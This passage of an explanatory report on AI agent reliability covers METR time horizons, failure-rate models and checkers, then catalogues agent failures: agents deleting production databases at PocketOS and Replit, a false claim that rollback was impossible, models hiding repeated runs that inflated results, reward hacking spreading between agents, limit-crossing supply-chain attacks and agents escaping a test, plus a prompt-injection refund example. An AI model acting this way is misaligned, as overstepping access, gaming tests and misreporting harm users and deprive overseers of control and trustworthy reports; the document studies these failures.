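The other objection is that varied behaviour can be useful. A brainstorming tool that produced the same ideas every time would be consistent but of little value, and an agent that tries several routes may find a better one. Rabanser and colleagues reply that users can leave out or reweight any dimension that does not suit the job. This is sensible, but it weakens the case for a single reliability score, because if the right weights depend on the job, there is no reason to expect an equal average of consistency, predictability and robustness to suit any particular buyer.

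Later frameworks have moved towards separate scores. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) keeps the four dimensions and adds two more, recoverability and governability, for systems that act on the outside world or keep a memory. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends many of the same measures but does not combine them. Under its method, testers set a minimum for each result before the runs begin, so a high score on one measure cannot make up for a failure on another. A shop could then bar an agent from paying refunds if the agent sometimes skipped the identity check, however consistent it was otherwise.

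## Why long tasks fail more often

The refund agent settles a request in about five steps. An agent that moves the shop's order history into a new database might need hundreds, and each extra step is another chance to go wrong. In the simplest model, every step succeeds with the same probability p, independently of the others, and one failed step ruins the run. A run of n steps then succeeds with probability pⁿ. An agent that gets 99% of its steps right would complete 82% of 20-step tasks but only 37% of 100-step tasks. To complete 90% of the 100-step tasks, it would need to get about 99.9% of its steps right.

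Real runs violate all of these assumptions, often in ways that help the agent. An agent can notice and fix a mistake, for example by searching again when an order number returns no results. If it fixes nine mistakes in ten, its failure rate per step drops from 1% to 0.1%, and it completes 98% of 20-step tasks instead of 82%. Steps also differ in importance. A clumsy sentence in the email, for example, doesn't affect the refund.

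Mistakes may also cluster in certain tasks. Suppose the agent makes no mistakes on nine tasks in ten, and gets one step in ten wrong on the rest. It still gets 99% of its steps right on average, but it completes 91% of 20-step tasks, because most of its mistakes occur in tasks that an earlier mistake has already ruined.

An early mistake can also carry through the rest of a long task. If the agent opens the wrong customer's record at step 2, it can carry out every later step correctly and still refund the wrong person. This makes no difference in the simple model, where the first mistake already ruins the run, but it makes repair much harder. An agent that notices the mistake at step 15 has thirteen steps to redo, and it can't take back any email it has already sent.

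### How METR estimates a time horizon

Counting steps is also a poor way to compare tasks, because one agent may need five steps where another needs fifty. METR instead measures a task by how long a skilled person would take. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced this method to put models as different as GPT-2 and o1 on one scale.

The revised version of the test has 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. For most of them, METR paid professionals to do the task and took the geometric mean of the successful times. It relied on estimates for the rest. An agent attempts each task several times, and each attempt either passes or fails. As METR's analysis of March 2026 explains, the researchers then fit an S-shaped logistic curve to the results:

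success rate = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the time a human takes to do the task, h is the 50% horizon (the value of t at which the agent succeeds half of the time), and β is how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon, where the agent succeeds 80% of the time, is h × (1/4)^(1/β).

A two-hour horizon does not mean an agent works for two hours, as the comparison with Claude Code's turns showed. Success also varies among tasks of similar length, so an agent with that horizon does not have a 50% chance on every two-hour task. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of the tasks close to its horizon, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Horizons also vary by kind of work. According to a METR note from January 2026, they were 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that involve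 looking at a screen and clicking, partly because the models perceived images poorly.

Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, had a 50% horizon of just under 12 hours and an 80% horizon of about 1 hour 10 minutes. METR's confidence interval for the 12-hour figure ran from 5 to 66 hours, according to the newsletter Understanding AI. In May, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its existing tasks. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, puts that model's 80% horizon at 4 hours.

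The warning stems from a shortage of long tasks. Only 31 of the 228 would take a person eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on five of those. In November 2026, an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Its title also describes those capabilities as "getting harder to measure".

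The rate of growth is more certain than any single horizon. On the revised tasks, the 50% horizon has doubled about every 131 days since 2023. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reworked the analysis to allow for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10%, while the horizons could shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

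### A constant rate of failure

The philosopher Toby Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, found that METR's early results could be explained by a simple rule, in which an agent has a constant chance of failing for each minute a person would need to do the task. This is the step-by-step formula with minutes of human work in place of steps. One reason to expect this, given in Forethought's version of the paper, is that a task consists of a series of steps, and failing at any of them could end the attempt.

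Under this rule an agent's success rate falls in the way that a radioactive substance decays, and the 50% horizon is its half-life:

success rate = 2^(−t/h)

If the rule held, an agent with a 50% horizon of 16 hours would have a 0.07% chance of failing per minute of human work. It would succeed on 25% of 32-hour tasks, 80% of 5-hour tasks and 99% of 14-minute tasks. Anyone could then calculate from a published 50% horizon the longest task to give an agent at the success rate the job required.

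The published 80% horizons are a way to test it. In the table, the o3 and GPT-5 figures are METR's early estimates, as reported by tdo (2025) in *tdko's Shortform*, and those for Claude Opus 4.6 come from the revised tasks.

| AI model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon, METR's estimate | 80% horizon, half-life rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 1 h 32 min | 20 min | 30 min |
| GPT-5 | 2 h 17 min | 25 min | 44 min |
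| Claude Opus 4.6 | 11 h 59 min | about 1 h 10 min | 3 h 51 min |

The rule overestimates the 80% horizon every time, and for Claude Opus 4.6 it does so by a factor of more than three. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because METR estimates 80% horizons from a fitted curve instead of observing them directly. METR's March analysis found that other reasonable curves could cut a recent model's 50% horizon by up to 35% and raise its 80% horizon by up to 100%. Applying both maximum changes to Claude Opus 4.6 would almost remove the discrepancy, but a single curve might not produce both.

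Ord has since abandoned the rule on better evidence. Gus Hamilton fitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, a standard tool for studying survival times, which adds one number, k, to the half-life formula:

success rate = 2^(−(t/h)^k)

The rate of failure is constant if k is 1 and falls as the task goes on if k is below 1. Hamilton found values around 0.6, and significantly below 1 for every model. Ord accepts this result in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*. The result implies that agents do better than the half-life rule predicts on tasks longer than their 50% horizon, and worse on shorter ones.

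Figures from real work also suggest that success falls more slowly with task length than a constant failure rate would predict. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October its agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35% of those that would take four to eight. If the failure rate were constant, doubling a task's length would square the success rate, so 46% would have dropped to about 21%. The March figures, 23% and 13%, show the same pattern. People may delegate different kinds of work at different lengths, which could affect these comparisons.

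An agent's rate of failure can fall over the course of a task even if the agent doesn't get better as it goes along. If some tasks suit an agent and others don't, the unsuitable ones produce most of the early failures, and the remaining runs are mainly on tasks the agent was always likely to finish. GPT-5's thirds fit this explanation. If it is correct, a manager could judge the risk of failure better from the kind of task than from its length.

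The time a task takes a human is also an uneven measure of its difficulty for AI. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) compared 26 AI systems on the 228 tasks and found that difficulty for AI hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes of human time. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

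At high reliability, the estimated horizon depends heavily on the choice of curve. With k at 0.6, an agent with a 16-hour horizon would have an 80% horizon of about 2 hours 25 minutes, and a 99% horizon of about 50 seconds instead of 14 minutes. Ord notes that METR's logistic curve fits the data slightly better than Hamilton's, yet their 99% horizons differ by a factor of 20. He concludes that nobody knows what these horizons are.

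### Will higher reliability follow?

METR's 50% and 80% horizons have grown at similar rates, so it expects horizons at higher levels of reliability to follow a similar trend. Two other findings support this. The value of k has changed little from one model to the next, while the rate of failure has dropped at every stage of a task. When METR compared ways of fitting its curve, the version with the same slope for every model best predicted results on tasks left out of the fit.

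If the curve keeps its shape, every horizon grows at the same rate, and the 99% horizon stays a few years behind the 50% horizon. At one doubling every 131 days, the 99% horizon would reach the present 50% horizon in about 2.2 years under the half-life rule, or about 3.7 years under the more pessimistic curve with k at 0.6. The pessimistic curve shrinks the present 99% horizon from minutes to seconds, but adds only a year and a half to the wait. Anyone who expects agents to need supervision on long tasks indefinitely has to explain why the trend would stop.

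The step from 80% to 99% is the weak point. METR calculates both the 50% and the 80% horizon from one curve with two adjustable numbers, so the two trends are not fully independent evidence. There is hardly any evidence near 99%. The January note estimates that measuring a 99% horizon would take about 300 very different tasks in each range of lengths, which is more than METR's whole suite contains. Almost all of those tasks would also have to be free of errors. If 2% of them were impossible because of a mistake in the test, no agent could score above 98%, and every 99% horizon would come out as zero.

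Some failures also have little to do with length. Agents occasionally fail very easy tasks, which strongly affects the estimates. When METR changed all of Claude Opus 4.6's results on tasks under 15 minutes to successes, the model's 80% horizon almost doubled, to over 2 hours. An agent that misreads one request in 50, even among short ones, has no 99% horizon, no matter how long its 50% horizon is. METR's expectation is therefore reasonable for a level like 90%, but closer to a guess at 99%.

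It is also unclear whether a 99% success rate is a fair standard, since people fail too. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* compares agents with METR's human baselines rather than a fixed success rate. METR's task times come only from people who succeeded. It left out failed attempts because people often failed for reasons unrelated to the task. ErnestScribbler found that counting those attempts raises the time horizons by 28% to 47%.

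Sources also disagree about whether agents' success rates fall faster than people's as tasks get longer. Hamilton's estimate of k for people was about 0.37. At that value, a person with the same 50% horizon as an agent would do better on very long tasks and worse on very short ones. Ord sees this as an important remaining gap, but a comment under *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)* argues that Claude Opus 4.5 has more or less closed it.

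The human figure is weak evidence. Taken literally, it implies that a person with a 16-hour horizon has a 99% horizon of less than a second. METR's contractors were also working quickly on unfamiliar problems, so their results are a poor guide to how a careful clerk handles a familiar job. Comparing the agent with people is the right approach when a shop is deciding whether to replace the clerk, but it doesn't reduce the number of wrong refunds that somebody has to find.

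### What a dependable checker changes

An agent that often makes mistakes can still finish a long task if something catches each mistake before the next step. If an agent has a 50% chance of getting each step right, it has about a one-in-a-million chance of getting 20 right in a row. If a check rejects every wrong step and lets the agent try again, the agent needs two attempts per step on average, or about 40 for the whole task. Even with a limit of ten attempts per step, it completes 98% of the tasks. The retries take extra time and computing power, and they only work if the agent can sometimes get each step right.

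Mathematics has a checker of this kind in Lean, a programming language for proofs. Its software accepts a proof only if every step follows logically from what came before. In August 2026, dozens of Claude agents used Lean to produce the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. According to Anthropic, the work took 11 days, and the proof contains 29,500 intermediate theorems and 13 million lines of Lean.

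A project of that size would have almost no chance of being correct without a checker. If each theorem had a 99.9% chance of being right, independently of the others, the chance that all 29,500 were right would be less than one in a trillion. Even Andrew Wiles's far shorter proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, presented in June 1993, had a serious gap. A reviewer's question exposed it two months into the checking, and the repair took a year.

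A checker like Lean stops wrong steps from going through, but it doesn't keep a long project organized. In the first attempts, the agents lost track of the project's state and stopped working together effectively. The run succeeded after Anthropic moved it to Prove2Me, a platform that DAPLab (2026), a research group at Columbia University, helped to build. Prove2Me maps all the theorem statements and how they depend on one another, so each agent could see what to attempt next.

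Lean also cannot check whether a theorem is the one people wanted, so an agent could write a flawless proof of a slightly different statement. Anthropic therefore used a separate program to confirm that the final statement matched the one in Mathlib, Lean's main public library. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean* adds that the proof contains no unproved placeholders, which agents can use to put off a difficult step. People still played a small part. Tianyi Peng, who led the work, occasionally told the agents which results to prove first.

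### Which ordinary work has a checker?

Very little work has a check as strict as Lean. Software comes closest, but its automated tests cover only the cases somebody thought to write down. In bookkeeping, the accounts must balance, which catches a mistyped amount but not a payment to the wrong supplier.

Partial checks help strong agents much more than weak ones. If a check catches 90% of wrong steps and sends them back for another attempt, an agent that gets 99% of its steps right would complete 98% of 20-step tasks, up from 82% without the check. An agent that gets half of its steps right would complete only about 15%. Each retry gives the weaker agent another chance to make a mistake that the check misses.

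Technical work can also be hard for agents. At OpenAI, agents succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring the training of a model, 35% of those for launching it, and 25% of those for writing the code that runs finished models for users. The last rate is low even though software has the best automatic checks of any field. The usual tests may miss much of what matters for this code, such as how it behaves under heavy use, or the work may just be harder.

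Some work cannot be checked automatically. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), citing *MIT Technology Review*, reports that models in METR's November update had to design new tests of AI systems, and METR's staff found none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Developers train models heavily on tasks that a program can mark, so agents tend to improve fastest in the fields where their mistakes are easiest to catch. The January note adds that work where mistakes are serious and hard to detect needs a success rate of 98% or more before it is worth automating.

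Code can check only part of the refund. A few lines can confirm that the order exists, that the refund is no larger than the price and that the shop hasn't already paid it, but no code can confirm that the customer's son used her card without permission. If the shop's rules make an exception for that, someone has to decide whether to believe her.

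## Failures that need a person to step in

A person has to step in when an agent doesn't prevent, repair or report a failure before the damage is done or becomes hard to undo. An agent has not failed if it passes the mother's refund request to a clerk because it can't tell whether to believe her, or if it searches for a mistyped order number, finds nothing and searches again.

Whether a person has to fix a mistake depends partly on the agent's surroundings. Suppose the refund agent pays the wrong customer and notices a minute later. If the bank holds payments for an hour, the agent can cancel the transfer itself. If the money moves at once, a clerk has to ask the recipient to send it back.

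These failures can arise in at least six ways. The refund examples in the table are illustrations.

| Mechanism | How it could affect the refund agent | What the agent could notice |
|---|---|---|
| Misread goal or missing context | It refunds the full price of an order that the shop had already discounted | A gap between the price and the payment record |
| Exceeding its authority | It splits a $90 refund into two payments to get under its $50 limit | The limit, which is in its instructions |
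| False report of success | It tells the customer that the money is on its way after the transfer failed | The error message from the payment system |
| Errors spreading between agents | It copies a shortcut from another agent's notes that skips the identity check | That the shortcut breaks its own rules |
| Hostile instructions in what it reads | It obeys a line in a customer's email that poses as an order from the manager | That the order came from a customer |
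| Failing to stop or ask | It tries one account after another when a payment is blocked | That it has left the task it was given |

A single incident often involves several of these. The deletions of company databases at PocketOS and Replit are good examples because the people who lost the data wrote about them in detail.

### PocketOS, April 2026

PocketOS makes software that car rental firms use to manage bookings, payments and vehicles. On Friday, April 24, 2026, its coding agent deleted the company's live database. That weekend, the founder, Jer Crane, published an account titled *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*.

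The agent was Cursor, a coding tool, running Claude Opus 4.6. It was doing routine work in staging, a test copy of the system, when it found a mismatched login credential. Nobody had asked it to delete anything, but it tried to fix the mismatch by deleting a volume, a unit of storage at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's data. It did this with a token, a kind of password that lets software send commands, which it found in a file unrelated to its task. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains and did not know that it also allowed every other command, including deletion.

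The agent sent a single command, and nine seconds later the volume was gone. The volume had held the live database and the recent backups, and the newest copy Crane could restore was three months old. On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect rental cars, and the staff had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping his customers rebuild their reservations from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails.

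When Crane asked the agent for an explanation, it wrote that it had guessed, without checking, that the deletion would affect only staging. An explanation written afterwards may not identify what caused the action, but this one fits the facts. The agent could have avoided the mistake by checking whether the live system used the same volume, or by asking.

It also quoted a rule from its instructions against destructive commands that the user had not requested. Crane took this as proof that the agent had ignored its safety rules. But the quoted rule covers only commands in git, a tool for tracking changes to code, and deleting a storage volume is not a git command. The agent still should not have deleted the volume, and in its explanation it called the deletion far worse than anything the rule mentioned. However, when a rule names particular commands, the agent has to work out what else the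 rule should cover.

### Replit, July 2025

Replit's agent builds apps from descriptions in plain language. Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs, was using it to build a commercial product. He had told it not to change any code without permission, according to The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025). SaaStr's account mentions eleven warnings in capital letters. The agent kept making changes anyway. When some of its database queries returned nothing, it ran destructive commands on live business data.

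It then falsely told Lemkin that he could not restore an earlier version of the database. As The Stack pointed out, Replit's introductory documentation already described a rollback feature that covered database changes. Lemkin eventually recovered the data by hand (Nolan, 2025, *An AI-powered coding tool wiped out a software company's database*). The German outlet heise online puts his losses at about 100 hours of work (*Artificial intelligence*).

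The agent broke the ban on changes even though Lemkin kept repeating it, but its false statement about recovery may have a different cause. According to TechTarget, Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, said the agent lacked access to the right internal documentation. If so, it lacked the information to tell whether a rollback was possible and should have told Lemkin that. Instead, he had to doubt its answer and try the rollback himself.

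### The model, the permissions and the backups

Both incidents had causes besides the model's mistakes. At PocketOS, the model was wrong to run a command it could not reverse on the basis of a guess. But if the token had worked only for web domains, the command would have produced an error message. And if Crane had been able to cancel the deletion, he would have lost an afternoon at most.

Railway already gave anyone who deleted a volume in its dashboard 48 hours to cancel, but a deletion command sent by software took effect at once. Abdelwahab gives this account of the company's side in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. Eleven days before the PocketOS deletion, another customer had asked for help with a deleted volume in *Postgress volume lost*, a thread on Railway's public support forum, and an employee replied that deletions by software command were immediate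 and permanent. Railway extended the 48-hour delay to those deletions only after Crane's post.

Crane writes that Railway's tokens could not be limited at all. Abdelwahab replies that customers could already limit one to a single workspace, project or environment, but admits that the process didn't make this choice obvious. He describes limits on where a token works, but mentions control over what it can do only for outside apps that connect to an account. Even a narrower token, created to manage the live system's domains, might therefore have been able to delete that system's data.

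Railway eventually recovered everything from separate copies it keeps at another site in case of disasters. The deletion had made the backups look unavailable in the dashboard, and more than 30 hours later Railway still couldn't tell Crane whether recovery was possible. By then he had restored the three-month-old copy.

The main fault in the agent's environment at Replit was that previews, tests and the live product all used one database. With a separate test database, the agent's commands would have destroyed only test data. Replit began separating the test and live databases within days. But this kind of change would not have stopped the agent from telling Lemkin that recovery was impossible. The fault there lay with the model, or with whoever decided what information it received.

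Neither incident is therefore strong evidence of how often models make such mistakes, but both show how few safeguards there were to keep one mistake from causing the loss of a database. An ordinary script with the wrong volume number could have done the same damage with Crane's token, but it would not have searched unrelated files for a password. A company that uses agents has to treat every password an agent can read as a permission the company has granted.

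Crane argues that written instructions to a model are only advice, so his main recommendation is to build the limits into the systems that carry out its commands. Deleting data, for example, should require a confirmation that the agent cannot complete by itself, such as a text message to the owner. Nine seconds is too short for someone watching the agent to step in.

### Reports of success that did not happen

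A deleted database is at least obvious. A misleading report can pass unnoticed, because it removes the reader's reason to look further.

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which the research organisation Epoch AI asked two models, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, to invent a better method for the later stages of training a language model. Each had 3,000 hours on specialised chips and no internet access. Epoch compared their results with those of a recent human invention, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Neither model had seen the paper that introduced SDPO.

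On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's improvement. But it made training much slower, and when Epoch compared scores after similar training times, the legitimate part of the method achieved only 15%. Fable 5's method did not improve performance.

The write-ups made the work look better than it was. When the models struggled to make progress, both repeated almost identical training runs, which made it more likely that they would get a good score by chance. If scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten runs will be about 1.5 points above the true average, even if the method is useless. The traces show that both models recognised that this would inflate their results. Fable 5 described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the trained model). Its write-up mentioned the repeats only in passing and for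 only some of the results, and Sol's left them out. Both write-ups also described the methods as new and barely acknowledged the earlier work behind them.

The agents had therefore noticed the problem, and the failure was in what they reported. Owen and Bye leave open whether the cause was deliberate cheating, confusion or incoherent behaviour. Epoch's researchers had to check every result themselves, which used up some of the time the agents were supposed to save.

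Newer models scored higher but also overstated the originality of their work. GPT-6 Astra, which had probably seen the SDPO paper in training, got the best score by rebuilding part of the paper's method and did not mention its source. The study shows that a write-up can mislead without containing a false sentence, and a reviewer who checks only the stated facts would miss that. It covers only one research task and a handful of models, so it can't establish how often agents mislead their users.

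Cheating also makes agents harder to measure. METR (2026) estimated GPT-5.6 Sol's 50% time horizon at about 11 hours when it counted the model's attempts to cheat as failures, and at more than 270 hours when it counted them as successes. When it excluded them, the estimate was 71 hours, with a confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. An automated test that checked only whether each run passed would have produced the highest estimate, and only a review of the runs revealed the cheating.

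### How errors spread between agents

If other agents build on an agent's output, a person may have to correct many pieces of work instead of one. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents to test whether agents learn to cheat from one another. That total counts an agent once for each session in which it submitted work.

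Each agent received a programming problem and a set of tests for its code. One test was wrong, so every correct program failed it. The instructions banned tampering with the tests and writing code that checked for particular test inputs, and required agents to stop and explain if they could not finish. Agents could respond honestly by submitting correct code that failed or by reporting the faulty test. They cheated if they wrote code that gave the wrong answer the test required.

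Only 7% of agents cheated when they worked alone. In teams, each agent could open a shared file of its teammates' code from the previous round. The code was automatically labeled as accepted if it passed the tests and rejected if it didn't. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

The size of this effect depends on the set-up. One sentence in the team instructions said that code would be accepted if it passed the visible tests. Among agents with no teammates' code to copy, 30 of 68 cheated when the instructions included that sentence, and only 4 of 68 cheated without it. In another experiment, 44% of agents cheated when the file contained no accepted cheat, and 96% cheated when it contained one. That increase is large, but much smaller than the jump from 4% to 94%.

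Catching cheats did not always stop later agents from cheating. Vaid added an AI reviewer, which approved only one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw the cheat in the file still cheated. This was probably because the rejected code showed them how to pass the test. A line saying that an audit had reversed an earlier acceptance cut copying from 96% to 68%.

Warnings from honest agents worked better if they came early. With one cheater in a team and no warning, 61 of 80 agents cheated. One team chat message naming the faulty test reduced this to 12, and two messages reduced it to 2. But when the cheat was already marked as accepted in the file, 82% of agents cheated despite a warning.

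Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents and planted one cheater in each. Each agent could see the code of six neighbours, without labels. The share of agents that cheated rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

Whether the habit lasts seems to depend on what the agent remembers. When agents moved to a second problem in the same conversation, 70% of those that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of those that hadn't. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rates were 39% and 32%. In the large networks, none of the 3,055 agents cheated on the second problem. Starting a new conversation may therefore be an easy way to limit the damage.

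The agents' instructions included the rule, so they could have noticed that they were breaking it. Many wrote in their reasoning that the team's record made the cheat acceptable. A supervisor would have to reject the cheat, repair the test, and probably delete the cheat from the shared file, although Vaid did not test whether deleting it helps.

About four in five of the agents ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments. Every task was a programming problem that an honest agent could not pass. The percentages are therefore a poor guide to how much cheating a company should expect. The finding that a rejected example can still spread is more useful, because many companies let agents read each other's work.

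### Hostile instructions in what an agent reads

Vaid's agents were misled by a file that nobody had written to deceive them. An attacker can mislead an agent deliberately by hiding instructions in a web page, document or email that the agent will read. Security researchers call this *prompt injection*.

Prompt injection works because the shop's rules, the customer's message and the search results all reach the model as one stream of text, and the model has to distinguish instructions from information. A customer could send an email with a paragraph that looks like a note from the shop's manager and tells the agent to send the refund to a different account. If the agent followed that instruction, the trace would show a valid payment and the agent would report no error.

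Telling an agent that outside material is only information may be a weak defence. In one of Vaid's experiments, a header labelled a shared file as a description of what teammates had done, for information only. Among agents that ran on GPT-4.1, an older OpenAI model, 80% cheated with the header and 86% without it. The comparison is loose, because the file contained a useful trick rather than a false order. Newer models may also be better at separating information from instructions.

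An agent could notice a crude attack, such as an email from a customer that claims to come from the manager, but is less likely to notice one that looks like ordinary business. If the attack succeeds, a person has to recover the money, cancel any passwords the agent may have revealed and check what else it did after reading the message. A payment system that refuses to send refunds to a new account would prevent the loss of money even if the attack fooled the agent.

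### Carrying on instead of asking

Agents are useful because they keep going when they meet an obstacle, but this persistence becomes a failure when the obstacle is a deliberate limit or the whole approach is wrong. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes two research projects in which agents worked for six days each. The agents ignored explicit rules, misjudged the resources they had and did not abandon approaches that weren't working. The researchers had to judge the work once it was finished, when most of the effort had already gone into it.

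Telling an agent to stop doesn't always work either. Crane cites a December 2025 case in which a Cursor user typed an order not to run anything, and the agent acknowledged it and then ran more commands. A member of Cursor's team blamed a critical bug in how the product enforced its planning mode, which is supposed to keep the agent from making changes. The fault was in the scaffold, so a better model might not have helped.

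The trade-off between persistence and restraint led OpenAI to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026, a month before its planned release. According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*, the model was better than its predecessor at finishing complex tasks and less likely to give up early, but it also carried on without asking for permission and sometimes used outside tools or services when this could be unsafe. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, adds that in some tests it did not accurately disclose what it had done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model fell short both in staying within its authority and in how it described its work to users.

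The model it was built on, GPT-6 Astra, had shown similar behaviour. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* reports on tests by the UK government's AI Security Institute, which counted how often models made unauthorised supply-chain attacks in simulated cybersecurity exercises. These attacks plant harmful code in software that other people rely on. GPT-6 Astra made them in 29.2% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3%, and GPT-5.5 in none of a smaller set of runs. Some attacks continued after the instructions stated that any target not on the list was off limits. Sometimes the model reasoned that an action was outside its limits, then went ahead because it considered the action harmless or found no explicit ban.

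These rates do not apply to ordinary work. The exercises involved hacking and ran without OpenAI's usual safeguards, and the model may have behaved differently because it suspected it was in a simulation. Still, the increase from one model to the next is hard to reconcile with the idea that better models will naturally stay within the limits set for them. An agent that recognises a limit and crosses it anyway also can't be relied on to ask for help at that point.

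More encouragingly, the newest models that Rabanser and colleagues tested broke fewer rules in customer service than older ones. In Vaid's experiments, Claude Opus 5.5 saw a teammate's cheat that a faulty test had accepted 84 times, and it reported the test every time. But Vaid tested no other Anthropic model, and cites a separate study in which the earlier Claude Opus 4.7 copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5. How well an agent respects its limits seems to depend on the model and the task, so a company can't assume that an upgrade will be an improvement and has to test the new model on the company's own rules.

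### How rare are severe failures?

Published incidents can't be used to work out how often these failures happen, because they don't include a count of the runs in which nothing went wrong. They are also a biased sample. The PocketOS incident became widely known because the company's founder wrote an angry post about it, while the customer who had lost a Railway volume eleven days earlier posted a support thread that got one reply. Nothing in that thread indicates that an agent was responsible, but a loss caused by an agent could have gone just as unnoticed.

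The worst failures can involve large numbers of agents. According to Eastern Eye, more than 1,000 OpenAI agents took part in an incident targeting Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Digital Trends reports that the agents had escaped from a cybersecurity test and broken into outside accounts while trying to complete their assignment.

In Anthropic's usage data, 0.8% of tool calls looked irreversible, which gives a rough idea of how often agents could do lasting damage. Most of those calls were presumably actions that somebody wanted, such as sending an email, so the rate of severe failure must be far lower.

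Rare, expensive accidents can matter more than all of an agent's ordinary errors. If 2% of refunds go wrong and each mistake costs $20, these errors cost an average of 40 cents per refund. A one-in-10,000 chance of a $100,000 accident adds $10 per refund.

Such a risk is also hard for a single company to measure. If an event has not occurred in n independent runs, statisticians can be 95% confident that its rate is below about 3/n. A shop that has processed 1,000 refunds without a serious accident can conclude only that the rate is probably below 3 in 1,000. To lower that limit to 1 in 10,000, it would need about 30,000 refunds without a serious accident, and it would have to start counting again whenever it changed the model.

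## Test scores and performance in real work

*Demonstrated performance is* the result an agent achieves under conditions that the tester chooses. For example, a shop might test its refund agent on 1,000 old requests and find that it gets 90% right. The shop chose the requests, decided what counted as right and kept its order system unchanged during the test. *Operational performance* is what the agent achieves in real use, taking into account the human work needed to instruct it, check its output and fix its mistakes.

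An agent's test score and its performance in real work can differ a lot, even if it makes no more mistakes at work than it did in the test. Suppose a clerk needs six minutes per refund, so 1,000 refunds take 100 hours. An agent now handles them all and gets 90% right, but a clerk spends two minutes checking each one (33 hours) and 15 minutes correcting each of the 100 mistakes (25 hours). The shop saves about 42 hours, rather than the 90 that the success rate might suggest. If each check takes five minutes, the clerk works about 108 hours, which is more than the refunds took without the agent.

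Most of the evidence on this difference comes from software. Open-source projects already have maintainers who decide whether to accept each change, so researchers can compare their decisions with automated test results.

### One function, from the tests to later upkeep

In METR's *Research Update* (2025), an agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects. One task was to write a function that cuts a piece out of a text, counting characters the way a reader sees them. A family emoji, for example, can consist of seven codes, but the function has to treat it as one character.

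The project's developers had already done this task and written 26 tests for it. In one test, the text is three emoji, a tulip, a slice of pizza and a pointing hand, and a request for the second character must return the pizza. The agent could not see the tests, so it had no easy way to pass them without doing the task. A function that passes all 26 is probably correct and would get full marks on many benchmarks.

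A maintainer checks more than whether the code returns the right answers. The human version of this function calls the project's existing function for counting characters. The agent wrote its own helper to find every boundary between characters, and added three input checks that the human version leaves out. That may be harmless today, but the project now has two pieces of code that do nearly the same job, and someone who fixes a mistake in one may not know about the other. The maintainer also expects new tests and documentation, because another developer may have to change the function two years later.

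Across all the tasks, the agent passed the developers' tests in 38% of its attempts (±19 percentage points). METR's staff then read 15 of the attempts and found none that a maintainer could accept without more work.

| Problem | Attempts that passed the tests (4) | Attempts that failed the tests (11) |
|---|---|---|
| Main function missing or wrong | 25% | 100% |
| Too few new tests | 100% | 91% |
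| Missing or poor documentation | 75% | 89% |
| Formatting errors | 75% | 73% |
| Other problems with code quality | 50% | 64% |

Four attempts are too few to give reliable percentages, but the code that worked seems to have been about as untidy as the code that didn't.

Although none of the 15 attempts was up to standard, they could still save developers time. METR estimated that a developer would need 42 minutes on average to bring an attempt up to standard, or 26 minutes if it had passed the tests. The original developers took an average of 1.3 hours per task. On those figures, starting from the agent's code saves almost half of the work. But these are rough estimates by METR's own staff, and they exclude the time a developer would spend instructing the agent and waiting for it.

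In March, METR (2026) made a similar comparison using SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark that uses automated tests to mark solutions to 500 problems from open-source projects. Four maintainers from three of those projects reviewed 296 changes written by five models, the newest being Claude Sonnet 4.5. The reviewers did not know whether a person or a model had written each change.

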